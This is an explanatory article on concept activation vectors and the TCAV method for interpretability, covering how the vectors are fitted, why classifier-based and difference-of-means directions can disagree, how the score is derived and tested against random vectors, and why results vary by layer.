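# Concept activation vectors and TCAV: measuring a neural network's sensitivity to human concepts, and why the answer changes with the layer

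## Layers, activations and concepts as directions

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in a neural network's internal numbers that represents a property people can name, such as "striped". Researchers find it by comparing the network's internal numbers for striped pictures with those for other pictures. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then checks whether the property affects the network's decisions, for example whether pushing the network's internal numbers for zebra photographs towards "striped" raises its score for the class "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced both as part of interpretability, the area of machine learning research that tries to explain why trained networks give the outputs they do.

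### What a layer computes

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, passes it through a series of layers, and returns one number for each class. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds up the products, and applies a non-linear function to the sums, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as its input.

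A layer can produce a large number of activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) lists the sizes for ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Its input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Its last block of layers produces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position, or 100,352 numbers. To work with CAVs, researchers write this output as one long list and treat the list as a point, so a single zebra photograph becomes one point in a space with about 100,000 dimensions. The geometry that matters for CAVs works the same way in two dimensions, where it can be pictured.

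The final layer produces the logits, one raw score per class. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula then converts the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit.

Now choose a layer, call it l, and cut the network there. Everything from the input up to layer l is one function, g_l, and everything after it is another, h_l. In the notation of Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, a picture x passes through them like this:

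g_l(x) = a_l  (picture to activations)

h_l(a_l) = logits  (activations to class scores)

The cut changes nothing in the network. Cutting early gives a short g_l and a long h_l, cutting late gives the reverse, and the logits come out the same either way. (Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, use the same two letters the other way round, a trap for anyone reading the papers side by side.)

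### Gradients, and the trouble with pixel maps

Suppose layer l had only two activations. For one zebra photograph, raising the first slightly increases the zebra logit at a rate of 3 per unit, and raising the second slightly decreases it at a rate of 1 per unit. The gradient of the zebra logit is the list of these rates, (3, −1). Multiplying each rate by the matching number in any direction of length one, then adding the results, gives the rate in that direction. In the direction (0.6, 0.8), for example, the logit changes at a rate of 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 per unit. This rate holds only for small steps because h_l is not linear, and a different zebra photograph will usually have a different gradient.

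The same calculation, applied to each pixel of the input, produces a saliency map. The map shows the rate at which the zebra logit changes with each pixel. Larger rates appear brighter, so the bright areas are the parts of the image that most affect the score. Saliency maps were the standard way to explain an image classifier when Kim and colleagues wrote, and they developed TCAV in response to two weaknesses in these maps.

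A saliency map might highlight a zebra's flank because of the stripes, the strong contrast or the outline of a horse-like body, and it would look much the same in each case. Nicolson and colleagues describe this as showing "where" without "what". Each map also covers only one picture. Anyone who wants to know whether stripes matter for zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression, because the maps provide no way to test the concept "striped" directly.

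Kim and colleagues tested how badly saliency maps mislead people. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, then tested the networks without captions to work out whether each had relied more on the picture or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 online workers, who rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network. The workers identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Those who got it wrong were about as likely to be very confident as those who got it right. The study was small, with two kinds of saliency map and three classes, and the researchers were proposing an alternative method. It shows that people had trouble judging a concept's importance from pixel maps, but not that the maps are useless.

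Later work has not removed the worry. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still recommends such maps for debugging and first audits. But it points out that different methods can explain the same prediction quite differently, and that some produce maps that barely change when the network's weights change.

Kim and colleagues wanted a single number that measured a network's sensitivity, across a whole class of inputs, to a concept of the user's choosing. The method had to work without retraining or modifying the network, and the result had to make sense to someone with little knowledge of machine learning. The concept need not be one of the network's labels, so a classifier with no "striped" category can still get a score for "striped" if the user can supply some examples.

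### A concept as a direction

Go back to the layer with two activations, and plot a point for each of fifty striped pictures and fifty others. If the two groups fall in different parts of the plot, a straight line can separate them. A linear classifier is a rule of this kind. It gives each activation a weight, adds up the weighted activations and a constant, and calls the picture striped if the total is above zero:

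w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + b > 0

The points where the total is exactly zero form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a flat surface called a hyperplane in 100,000. The weights (w₁, w₂) form an arrow perpendicular to the boundary. This arrow is the CAV, and moving along it is the shortest way from the side without stripes to the side with them.

A classifier will always yield a vector, but that vector means "striped" only if the concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. Adding the same vector to the activations of a shirt, a sofa or a horse would then make them more like those of a striped one.

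The idea that concepts are directions is older than CAVs. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its appeal to a 2013 finding about language models that turn words into lists of numbers. The list for "king" minus the list for "queen" was close to the list for "man" minus the list for "woman", as if a single direction represented gender across the whole vocabulary. The finding was less general than it seemed, since one well-known set of word vectors scored 75% on a test of such analogies but under 30% on a larger test.

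Researchers now call this idea the linear representation hypothesis, which has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a direction. This is hard to defend because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models of the current design, but accepts that directions approximate many human concepts well enough to be useful. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. The weak version, that some features are directions, is safe to assert, but it is nearly impossible to refute and does not establish whether "striped" is one of them.

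As *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out, a classifier can separate examples of a concept from other examples even when the concept has no consistent direction. The shift from plain to striped might run one way for shirts and another way for animals, and a flat boundary could still separate striped from plain.

The choice of concept matters too. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained on its activations were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a square held a black or a white piece. When the researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy at the fourth of seven layers rose to 99%. The activations had contained the information all along, but in terms the researchers hadn't first considered. TCAV has the same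 problem because the user chooses the concept. A weak result for "striped" could mean that the network doesn't use stripes, or that it groups textures in a way people have no ready word for.

### What a probe can show

The Othello classifiers are linear probes, the direct forerunners of CAVs. Alain and Bengio froze trained networks and fitted a separate linear classifier to the activations of each layer. They compared these probes to thermometers placed around a building, which measure the temperature without changing it. In ResNet-50, where the probes had to choose among many classes of picture, the error rate was 94% at an early block and 31% at the last, falling at almost every block in between.

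Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so it can keep or lose information about the picture, including its class, but can't add any. The later layers rearrange the points until a flat boundary can separate the classes. Similarly, a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file's raw bytes may hold equal information, but a person can easily recognize the lion only in the photograph.

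Alain and Bengio mostly trained probes to predict the network's own classes, but they noted that the labels could be anything. They also noted that a probe in effect tests whether a given part of the network holds any information about some factor. If that factor is "striped", the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary is a CAV.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains the information, but not that the network's output depends on it. For example, Alain and Bengio probed a small handwritten-digit classifier before training, when its weights were still random. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, even though the network had learned nothing about digits.

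In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) treats it as a main limitation of probing that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. He and two colleagues trained language models on data in which some property of the sentences never varied, so it couldn't help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from the trained models. But another group he cites found that the model's predictions tended to follow the properties that were easiest to extract. Finding a property in a model is therefore some evidence that the model uses it, but weak evidence on its own. A failed probe is also weak evidence that a property is absent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a layer may contain information that a particular probe misses.

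Lee and colleagues distinguish between how a network forms a representation, as it turns the input into activations at layer l, and how it uses that representation, as h_l maps the activations to the output. A probe examines only how the representation is formed. TCAV takes the direction the probe finds and uses the gradient of h_l to test whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra logit. This goes further than testing whether stripes can be read from the layer.

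The size of this advance is debatable. Barez and colleagues still group CAVs with probes, as methods that in general give no causal evidence about a concept's role. They would accept a stronger claim only after researchers change the activations and observe the effect. This caution seems right, because a gradient describes the response to a tiny, artificial change in the activations, and a direction labelled "striped" may also represent things other than stripes.

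### Where CAVs are in use, and the matter of the layer

CAVs are still used mainly on image models. *ConEx* (2026) builds CAVs from image segments and uses them to draw a separate saliency map for each concept, which adds the information about concepts that ordinary saliency maps lack. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses CAVs to measure how sensitive a classifier is to a confounder, a feature that correlates with a class in the training data but should not affect the answer.

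TCAV has been used in medicine from the start. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They found that a kind of aneurysm scored high for the mild grade, though doctors associate it with a more severe grade. The network often mistook mild cases for moderate ones, and the doctor they consulted said she would have liked to tell it to give the aneurysms less weight. Nicolson and colleagues list later work on skin lesions, breast cancer and tissue slides, and think several of those studies needed more checks on their CAVs.

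The method has also been used beyond images. Wenkmann and Garreau ran it on images, tables, text and data that mixes several kinds, and mention a version for video. In language models, closely related methods are more common than CAVs themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) computes a vector for each of 500 words by subtracting average activations from the activations for a prompt about the word, then adds the vector to the model's activations as it runs to see how it responds. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) extracts directions for words and phrases such as "Jupiter" in much the same way, layer by layer, in models that handle both text and images. Both papers assume that a concept is a direction, though neither fits a classifier to find it.

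All of this work requires choosing a layer, and there is no agreed way to do so. The introspection experiments mostly used layer 37 of their model because, together with the chosen strength of the added vector, it gave the strongest effect. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) says that finding a concept vector may require trying several layers. For image classifiers, the *Reproducibility study* reports that researchers usually choose a deep layer, though shallower ones may suit some concepts better. Lee and colleagues report that experiments on language models tend to find the clearest directions in the middle layers, while the mathematical arguments for expecting directions at all cover only the last layer.

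The choice of layer matters because TCAV results can differ between layers. Nicolson and colleagues observe that people who use TCAV generally want to know about the model as a whole. A CAV, however, applies to only one layer, and testing every layer can require more computation than they have available. If "striped" favours "zebra" at one layer and counts against it at another, it is not obvious which result, if either, describes the network.

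## How a concept activation vector is computed

The basic method, which takes the CAV from the weights of a linear classifier, has changed little since Kim and colleagues introduced it. Later researchers have mostly debated whether to use those weights, because the direction that best separates two sets of pictures can differ from the direction in which a concept such as stripes changes the activations.

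### From pictures to a vector

The first step is to choose a layer. As a rule of thumb, networks learn simple concepts, such as colours and edges, in early layers, and more abstract ones, such as a sticking plaster on skin, closer to the output (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, *Navigating Neural Space*, 2022).

The user then collects a probe dataset made up of concept examples, here pictures of striped things, and a random set, usually the same number of ordinary photographs. The concept examples need not come from the network's training data. About 50 is common, though Kim and colleagues used 30 per concept, found with an image search engine, when they tested whether "arms" mattered to the class "dumbbell". In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) varied the number on three networks and recommended at least 60. The choice of random set matters because the vector will point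 from the random set to the concept set and reflect whatever difference there is between them. If the striped pictures are all close-ups of fabric and the random ones are all landscapes, a classifier can separate them without using stripes.

The user runs each picture through the network up to layer l, records the activations there, and flattens them into one long list. Flattening preserves position, because a stripe detector's responses in the top left and bottom right corners are separate entries with separate weights.

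Now the user fits the linear classifier, looking for weights w and a constant b that make the weighted total, written w · a + b for short, positive for concept examples and negative for random ones. Dividing w by its own length gives the CAV:

v = w / ‖w‖

This step keeps only the direction and drops the constant b, because b shifts the boundary without turning it. The vector v points towards the concept when the concept examples are labelled positive. Swapping the labels would reverse v and the sign of every sensitivity computed from it.

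### Checking the classifier

Before using the vector, the user should test the classifier on pictures it was not fitted to. High accuracy on the fitting examples is almost no evidence that it will work on others. In a plane, a straight line can separate any three points that are not in a row, however they are labeled. In 100,352 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for 100,353 points, and a probe dataset has perhaps 100. Kim and colleagues warn that even a randomly chosen set of images will produce a CAV.

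They therefore measured accuracy on a held-out set a third the size of the fitting set. Schmalwasser and colleagues had 120 pictures for each of 48 patterns. For each pattern, they fitted the classifier on 60 pictures and tested it on pictures from the other 60. With equal numbers of concept and random pictures, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their standard classifiers averaged between 81% and 93%, depending on the network. On a network for chest X-rays, with concepts taken from the radiologists' reports, the average was only 71%.

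An accuracy near 50% is a reason to discard the vector, though the layer may still represent the concept in a form that a flat boundary can't separate. When the sets differ in size, high accuracy can also hide a failure. With 50 concept pictures and 1,000 random ones, a classifier that always answers "random" is right 95% of the time. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out this problem for extreme imbalance.

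High accuracy means that the classifier has found some difference between the two sets, but it doesn't show whether that difference is the intended concept. Kim and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they took pictures that hadn't been used to fit the classifier and ranked them by how closely their activations pointed along the CAV. The top three pictures of stripes for a "CEO" vector were pinstripes, and the top three pictures of neckties for a "model women" vector all showed women wearing neckties. Second, they started from a random image and altered it to move its activations as far along the CAV as possible. The vector for "knitted" produced something like knitting. Both checks require a person to judge the images, but they can reveal that a vector represents the wrong thing, which accuracy alone can't.

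### Relative CAVs

A relative CAV uses a second concept in place of the random images, so the classifier learns to separate one concept from the other. Kim and colleagues noticed that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, tend to have CAVs that point in similar directions, so testing each against random images may not distinguish them. For three textures, they used images of one as positive examples and pooled images of the other two as negative examples, so that "striped" meant striped as opposed to dotted or meshed. Many of their published results, including those for zebras, use relative CAVs. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) starts from this form and defines a CAV as a vector from one concept to another.

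A relative CAV compares one concept with another, such as stripes with dots, instead of with random images. Between the sets' average activations, the step from dotted to striped equals the step from random to striped minus the step from random to dotted. If, at the rates given by the gradient, the step from random to striped raises a class's logit by 3 and the step from random to dotted raises it by 5, then the step from dotted to striped lowers it by 2, even though stripes favour the class. A negative result for a relative CAV therefore means only that the concept favours the class less than the alternative does, and adding a different texture to the comparison can change the result.

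### Ways to fit the boundary

Many flat boundaries can separate 100 points in a space this large, so the choice of classifier decides which one the user gets. Kim and colleagues' paper asks only for a linear classifier. In practice most people use a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side. With the label t set to +1 for a concept example and −1 for a random one, it keeps the following quantity, the hinge loss, small on average:

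max(0, 1 − t(w · a + b))

An example on the correct side and outside the gap has zero loss and doesn't affect the result. Examples on the edge of the gap, inside it, or on the wrong side determine the boundary and are called support vectors. A penalty on the length of w discourages large weights.

Logistic regression turns w · a + b into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−(w·a+b)), that the picture shows the concept, and chooses the weights that make the observed labels most likely. Every example influences the weights, though those far from the decision boundary on the correct side have little effect. Ridge regression treats the labels as numbers to predict and minimises the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights.

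The simplest method fits nothing. It takes the mean activations of the concept examples and subtracts the mean activations of the random set:

v ∝ mean(concept) − mean(random)

Pahde and colleagues call this difference of means a pattern-based CAV, and *E-TCAV* (2026), which uses it in preference to an SVM, calls it SignalCAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues' FastCAV instead subtracts the mean of all the examples from the concept mean. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, showed that this changes only the vector's length. FastCAV is exactly half the difference of means when the two sets are of equal size, and some other fraction when they are not. Because the direction is the same, the accuracy and the sign of every sensitivity are too. They also showed that ridge regression with a heavy enough penalty on the weights gives approximately this direction.

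### Speed and agreement

FastCAV's main advantage is speed. An SVM needs repeated passes over very long lists of numbers, and TCAV needs many CAVs for each concept. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared the two methods on eight image networks and report that FastCAV was on average 46 times faster, and at most 64 times. Those figures match their timings for the layer just before the output. Averaged over all the layers they tested in ResNet-50, the time to compute one vector fell from 135 seconds to 1.1, a factor of about 120. For the network with the most activations, the SVM calculations over all layers exceeded a four-day limit and produced no result.

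A smaller comparison included more classifiers. These are the averages for ResNet-50:

| Method | Time (seconds) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FastCAV (difference of means) | 0.016 | 89% |
| Ridge regression | 0.31 | 93% |
| SVM (hinge loss) | 2.9 | 87% |
| Fisher discriminant | 7.8 | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 8.4 | 92% |

The four most accurate methods are hard to rank because accuracies varied so much between concepts and layers, and the order changed from network to network. Ridge regression deserves more attention than it gets, since it avoids most of the SVM's computation and was slightly more accurate here.

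The Fisher discriminant explains why such a crude method can compete. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of a matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together within each set:

v ∝ Σ⁻¹ (mean(concept) − mean(random))

If the variation is equal in every direction and unrelated between directions, Σ does not change where the vector points, and Fisher's answer is the difference of means. An SVM gives the answer that Fisher's method would give on the support vectors alone. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that, with 50 pictures on each side, between 52% and 88% of the concept pictures and between 79% and nearly 100% of the random ones were support vectors. Under these conditions, the SVM and FastCAV should agree. Schmalwasser and colleagues call the assumptions strong, and real activations are unlikely to vary equally in every direction.

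The vectors from the two methods are usually compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Across the networks that the SVM could handle, the average was between 0.81 and 0.90. Two unrelated directions in so many dimensions would score close to 0, so the methods clearly agree in part. However, a cosine of 0.81 is an angle of about 36 degrees, and at the layer just before the output of one network the average fell to 0.68, or about 47 degrees. A user who cares only about accuracy can ignore a gap of that size, but it may matter for TCAV, because the same gradient can give sensitivities with opposite signs for the two vectors.

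Schmalwasser and colleagues found little sign of this when they ran TCAV with both FastCAV and an SVM. For the class "ladybug" in GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, both methods ranked "polka-dotted" and "striped" above "zigzagged", especially in later layers. In a related method that finds its own concepts, stripes scored 0.78 for "lionfish" with FastCAV and 0.73 with an SVM. These results are encouraging, but they are a handful of examples compared largely by eye, so they don't establish whether the scores agree in general.

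The time saved makes new experiments possible. The same researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and fitted vectors for texture concepts after every pass through the training data, using 100 random sets each time. The accuracy of the CAVs and the accuracy of the network jumped at the same moments, when the researchers cut the size of the training steps.

### When the best separator points the wrong way

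Pahde and colleagues object to more than the speed of classifier-based CAVs. A classifier is trained to tell two sets apart, and it can do that best by using activations unrelated to the concept. This objection comes from brain imaging, where researchers had found that a linear classifier's weights reflect unrelated variation in the data as well as the signal of interest.

Take a layer with two activations, and suppose that every picture produces

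a = c(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

Here c is 1 if the picture has stripes and 0 if it doesn't, while d is some large, unrelated quantity, perhaps brightness. Stripes add 1 to the first activation and leave the second alone. Brightness shifts both by the same amount. Four pictures might look like this:

| Picture | c | d | Activations | First activation | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped, bright | 1 | 10 | (11, 10) | 11 | 1 |
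| Striped, dark | 1 | −10 | (−9, −10) | −9 | 1 |
| Plain, bright | 0 | 10 | (10, 10) | 10 | 0 |
| Plain, dark | 0 | −10 | (−10, −10) | −10 | 0 |

Only the first activation responds to stripes, but it is useless on its own for sorting these pictures because brightness affects it much more than stripes do. Subtracting the second activation cancels the brightness and leaves exactly c, so a classifier will learn the weights (1, −1) and sort every picture correctly. The second activation gets a weight of −1 even though stripes don't affect it. Adding stripes to a picture moves its activations along (1, 0), not (1, −1).

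Now let the gradient of the zebra logit be (0.5, 1). The two candidate vectors give these sensitivities:

(0.5, 1) · (1, −1) = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5

(0.5, 1) · (1, 0) = 0.5

Adding stripes to the picture would raise the logit by 0.5, but the classifier's CAV gives a negative sensitivity, which implies that stripes lower it. Rescaling the vectors to length one would change the size of the first number but not its sign. If every zebra photograph had this gradient, the TCAV score (the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity) would be 0 with the classifier's CAV and 1 with the other vector.

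To see why, split the classifier's vector into stripes and brightness: (1, −1) = 2(1, 0) − (1, 1). A step along it adds two units of stripes and removes one unit of brightness. This network's zebra logit rises by 1.5 per unit of brightness, three times as much as per unit of stripes, so the loss of brightness outweighs the gain in stripes. The classifier is perfectly accurate, so no held-out test would reveal the problem. The 45-degree angle between the two vectors is not extreme, since it is within the range that Schmalwasser and colleagues measured between FastCAV and the SVM.

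Pahde and colleagues worked out a more general version, in which some noise runs along a line at an angle τ to the second axis and some spreads evenly in all directions. If the noise along the line has a variance of 1 and the even noise has a variance of σ², the weights that keep the stripes signal while letting through the least noise are proportional to

(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ))

At 45 degrees with no even noise, this is (1, −1) again. When σ² is 0.5, it becomes (1, −0.5), and the zebra sensitivity in the example is exactly zero. More even noise makes the sensitivity positive. These changes come only from unrelated variation in the pictures, since the network treats stripes the same way throughout.

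The scale of the activations causes a similar problem. If someone multiplies the first activation by 1,000, stripes change it by 1,000 times as much, and the concept's true direction tilts towards it. A logistic regression without a penalty makes that activation's weight 1,000 times smaller, which keeps the predictions the same but tilts the CAV away from it. Standardising the activations first reduces this effect, but Pahde and colleagues say that people commonly skip this step when fitting CAVs.

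### Pattern-based CAVs

Their remedy is to turn the regression round. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. A pattern-based CAV predicts each activation from the label, by asking how much that activation changes on average when the concept is present:

h = cov(a, t) / σ_t²

The numerator is the covariance of each activation with the concept label t, and σ_t² is the variance of the label. With labels of 0 and 1, the ratio simplifies to the difference of means. In the table above, the striped pictures average (1, 0) and the plain ones average (0, 0), so the difference is (1, 0), which is the true direction. Brightness has no effect because it is as common among striped pictures as among plain ones.

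To test this on real networks, Pahde and colleagues built datasets where they could add or remove a concept. They wrote timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. For each pair of pictures, with and without the concept, they treated the change in activations as the concept's true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to this direction than SVM vectors at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image network, on all three datasets. The SVM vectors were better at separating the pictures, as expected from the argument above.

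The design of this test favours the pattern-based vector, because the average change over many pairs is itself a difference of means. The test is still sensible, since people who ask whether stripes matter to a network usually want to know what would happen if a picture had stripes, which a paired comparison measures.

A second test used the birds directly. Each of ten classes had one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and the other parts were random, so a network could succeed only by using the defining part. TCAV scores for these parts should therefore be far from 0.5, which indicates no influence. With pattern-based CAVs, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. With classifier-based CAVs, they were closer to 0.5 in two networks and equally far from it in the third. However, the test measured only distance from 0.5, so a part that wrongly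 scored 0 would have counted as a success, just like one that scored 1.

The most practical evidence comes from repairing networks. Pahde and colleagues took networks that had learned to rely on the timestamps and trained them further with a penalty on sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of the decision that a separate explanation method attributed to the timestamp area fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern-based vector, but only to between 54% and 60% with the classifier-based ones. In some networks, the repair also lowered accuracy on clean pictures. With the pattern-based vector, ResNet-18's accuracy on clean pictures fell from 84% to 76%, while its accuracy on pictures that all carried the timestamp rose from 54% to 73%. Classifier-based vectors left accuracy on clean pictures almost unchanged but reached at most 60% on the timestamped ones.

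Difference of means has its own weakness. Brightness cancelled in the four-picture example because the sets were perfectly balanced, but real sets of 50 won't be. If d typically varies by about 10, the average brightness of two sets of 50 will differ by about 2 through chance alone, which is twice the effect of the stripes. The estimated vector would then give the wrong sign more than four times in ten. Larger sets shrink this error, and Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance due to the random set falls in inverse proportion to the set's size. A systematic difference between the sets is worse, because more data doesn't remove it. If people photograph striped things in brighter light, for example, the difference of means will always include brightness.

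The choice of method depends on how the vector will be used. Pahde and colleagues say that a classifier may be better for deciding whether a picture contains a concept. TCAV measures what happens when activations move along the vector, and for that purpose the case for the difference of means is strong, provided the two sets of examples are large and well matched. The SVM became the standard for TCAV even though it was designed for classification.

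### Concepts without a single direction

All of these methods return a single vector for the whole layer, which can't represent a concept like stripes if it shifts the activations for shirts in one direction and those for animals in another. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) proposed concept activation regions, which replace the vector with a region of activation space whose boundary can curve, so a concept can occupy several separate clusters. Their class score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. It describes how often the concept and the class occur together in the network's activations, not whether more of the concept would raise the class's logit.

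Concept Gradient, a method by Bai and colleagues, still measures how the class score changes with the concept. It fits a model of the concept, which can be nonlinear, and compares that model's gradient with the gradient of the class score at each picture. The direction for "striped" can therefore differ between a shirt and a zebra. If the concept model is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere and the method reduces to an ordinary CAV, apart from a scaling factor. In the brightness example, that CAV would again be (1, −1), so letting the direction vary between pictures does not by itself answer Pahde and colleagues' objection.

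## How the TCAV score is derived and tested

TCAV calculates how a class's logit would change if an image's activations moved slightly along the CAV. It does this for every image of the class, and the TCAV score is the fraction of those images for which the logit would rise.

### Concept sensitivity

Take one zebra photograph x with activations a at layer l, and let v be the CAV for "striped", with a length of one. Write h for the part of the network that turns these activations into the zebra logit. Adding a small multiple ε of the CAV changes the logit by h(a + εv) − h(a). Dividing by ε gives the change per unit of movement, and the concept sensitivity is the value this ratio approaches as ε shrinks to zero:

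S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε

Nobody has to take the steps one by one. In a tiny step, each activation aᵢ changes by εvᵢ, and the logit changes by that amount times gᵢ, the gradient's entry for that activation. Adding up these changes and dividing by ε leaves the dot product of the gradient and the CAV:

S(x) = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … = g · v

The dot product of the gradient (3, −1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 1, the same rate per unit calculated earlier. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for a photograph, and the user can reuse that gradient to test every concept at that layer.

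Because v has length one, the sensitivity also equals the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between the gradient and v. It is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees and negative when the angle is above 90. With so many dimensions, the angle is often close to 90 degrees, so a small error in the CAV can change the sign.

### The share of positive sensitivities

The TCAV score for a class at one layer is a simple proportion:

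TCAV = (number of class images with S(x) > 0) / (number of class images)

A score of 1 means that a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra logit for every zebra photograph. A score near 0.5 means the step raises it for about half of them, so the concept has no consistent effect. A score of 0 usually means the step lowers the logit every time. But Schnoor and colleagues point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero also fails the test S(x) > 0. A network whose zebra logit did not respond to stripes at all would therefore also score 0.

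The TCAV score reflects how the network responds to slightly more of the concept, which can differ greatly from how it responds when the concept is removed. Suppose a network adds 5 to the zebra logit once a picture has enough stripes, and adds nothing for more stripes. Most zebra photographs are far past the threshold, so their sensitivity is zero and the TCAV score is close to 0. Yet removing the stripes from any of these photographs would lower its zebra logit by 5, perhaps enough to change the prediction.

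Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) call this problem gradient saturation in *Best of both worlds*. They add that a high sensitivity doesn't show how much a larger change would matter either, since the prediction might rise from 0.9 to 0.92 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

TCAV measures how a class's logit changes, but the class's probability also depends on the other logits. If a step along the CAV raises the zebra logit by 1 and the horse logit by 2, the picture counts as positive for "zebra" even though "zebra" has become less likely relative to "horse".

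### What counting signs discards

Suppose a class has only five zebra photographs, with these sensitivities to "striped":

0.9, 0.4, 0.01, −0.02, −0.6

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. If the sensitivity for the third photograph changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the score drops to 0.4. Because the score is now below 0.5, a user would conclude that stripes count against zebras, even though the average sensitivity has hardly changed, from 0.138 to 0.134.

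Large changes in sensitivity can also leave the score unchanged. If the first sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.001, the score would stay at 0.6, although the network's strongest response to stripes had nearly disappeared. With 200 photographs, one change of sign moves the score by only 0.005, but many photographs may have sensitivities near zero, and changes in their signs are one source of the variation between repeated TCAV runs.

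*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) uses golf balls to show that the TCAV score leaves out the size of a concept's effect. The concepts "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributed far more to the prediction. A score of 1 for both would mean only that each consistently raises the logit, so a concept with a weak but consistent effect can rank first.

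Kim and colleagues chose to count the signs of the sensitivities because a share of images is easy to interpret, and noted that a different measure could take the sizes into account. As Schrouff and colleagues explain, sensitivities have no fixed scale, so a value of 0.9 has no obvious meaning on its own. If one layer's activations are ten times larger than another's but otherwise equivalent, its gradients are ten times smaller, and so are its sensitivities, but their signs stay the same.

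### Testing against random vectors

Any set of images produces a CAV, and any CAV produces a score, so a single high score proves little. If the zebra photographs have similar gradients, a vector within 90 degrees of one gradient will be within 90 degrees of most of the others, so even a meaningless vector can easily score 0.9.

Kim and colleagues dealt with this by repeating the procedure with the same concept images and a new random set each time, fitting a new CAV and calculating its score on each run. In the usual version, which Wenkmann and Garreau describe, the user divides a pool of random images into separate sets, one per CAV, and reports the mean score. The user also fits comparison vectors between two sets of random images to find out what scores arise when there is no concept.

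The mean score of these comparison vectors, called the null score, should be close to 0.5. If a vector pointing from random set A to random set B scores 0.8, swapping the two sets reverses the vector and the sign of every sensitivity, so the score becomes 0.2 (as long as no sensitivity is exactly zero). Both orders are equally likely, so high and low scores balance on average. With a limited number of vectors the balance is only approximate, so Nicolson and colleagues compare a concept's mean score with the null score they measured at the same layer. A mean above the null score indicates that the concept tends to raise the network's output for the class, and a mean below it indicates the opposite.

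A t-test then checks whether the gap between the two means is larger than chance would explain. Let m be the mean score of each group, s its standard deviation and n its number of vectors:

t = (m_concept − m_random) / √(s²_concept / n_concept + s²_random / n_random)

The further t is from zero, the smaller the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the true means were equal. The test looks for gaps in both directions (it is two-sided) because a concept can count for or against a class. It is Welch's t-test, which allows one group of scores to vary more than the other.

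The two best-documented set-ups differ in almost every setting:

| Setting | Kim and colleagues | Nicolson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CAVs per concept | Typically 500 | 30, unless stated otherwise |
| Comparison | 0.5 in the paper, random vectors in the code | Random vectors |
| Test | Two-sided t-test | Two-sided Welch's t-test |
| Threshold for p | α/2, where α is the chosen error rate | 0.01 |

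Schrouff and colleagues noticed the mismatch between the original paper and its code, asked its authors about it, and followed the code. The difference can change whether a concept passes the test. Suppose 30 CAVs for "striped" have a mean score of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.15, while 30 random vectors have a mean score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Comparing the "striped" scores with a fixed value of 0.5 gives a t of 3.7 and a p of about 0.001, so the concept passes, but comparing them with the random vectors' scores gives a t of 1.9 and a p of about 0.07, so it fails.

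The number of CAVs matters just as much. With the same means and standard deviations but 500 vectors in each group, t rises to 7.7 and the concept passes easily. A significant result therefore shows that the mean score differs from the null score, but not that the difference is large. Users should report both the score and the number of CAVs. The sample command that Kim and colleagues publish with their software specifies only two random runs, which is enough to demonstrate the program but far too few for a useful test.

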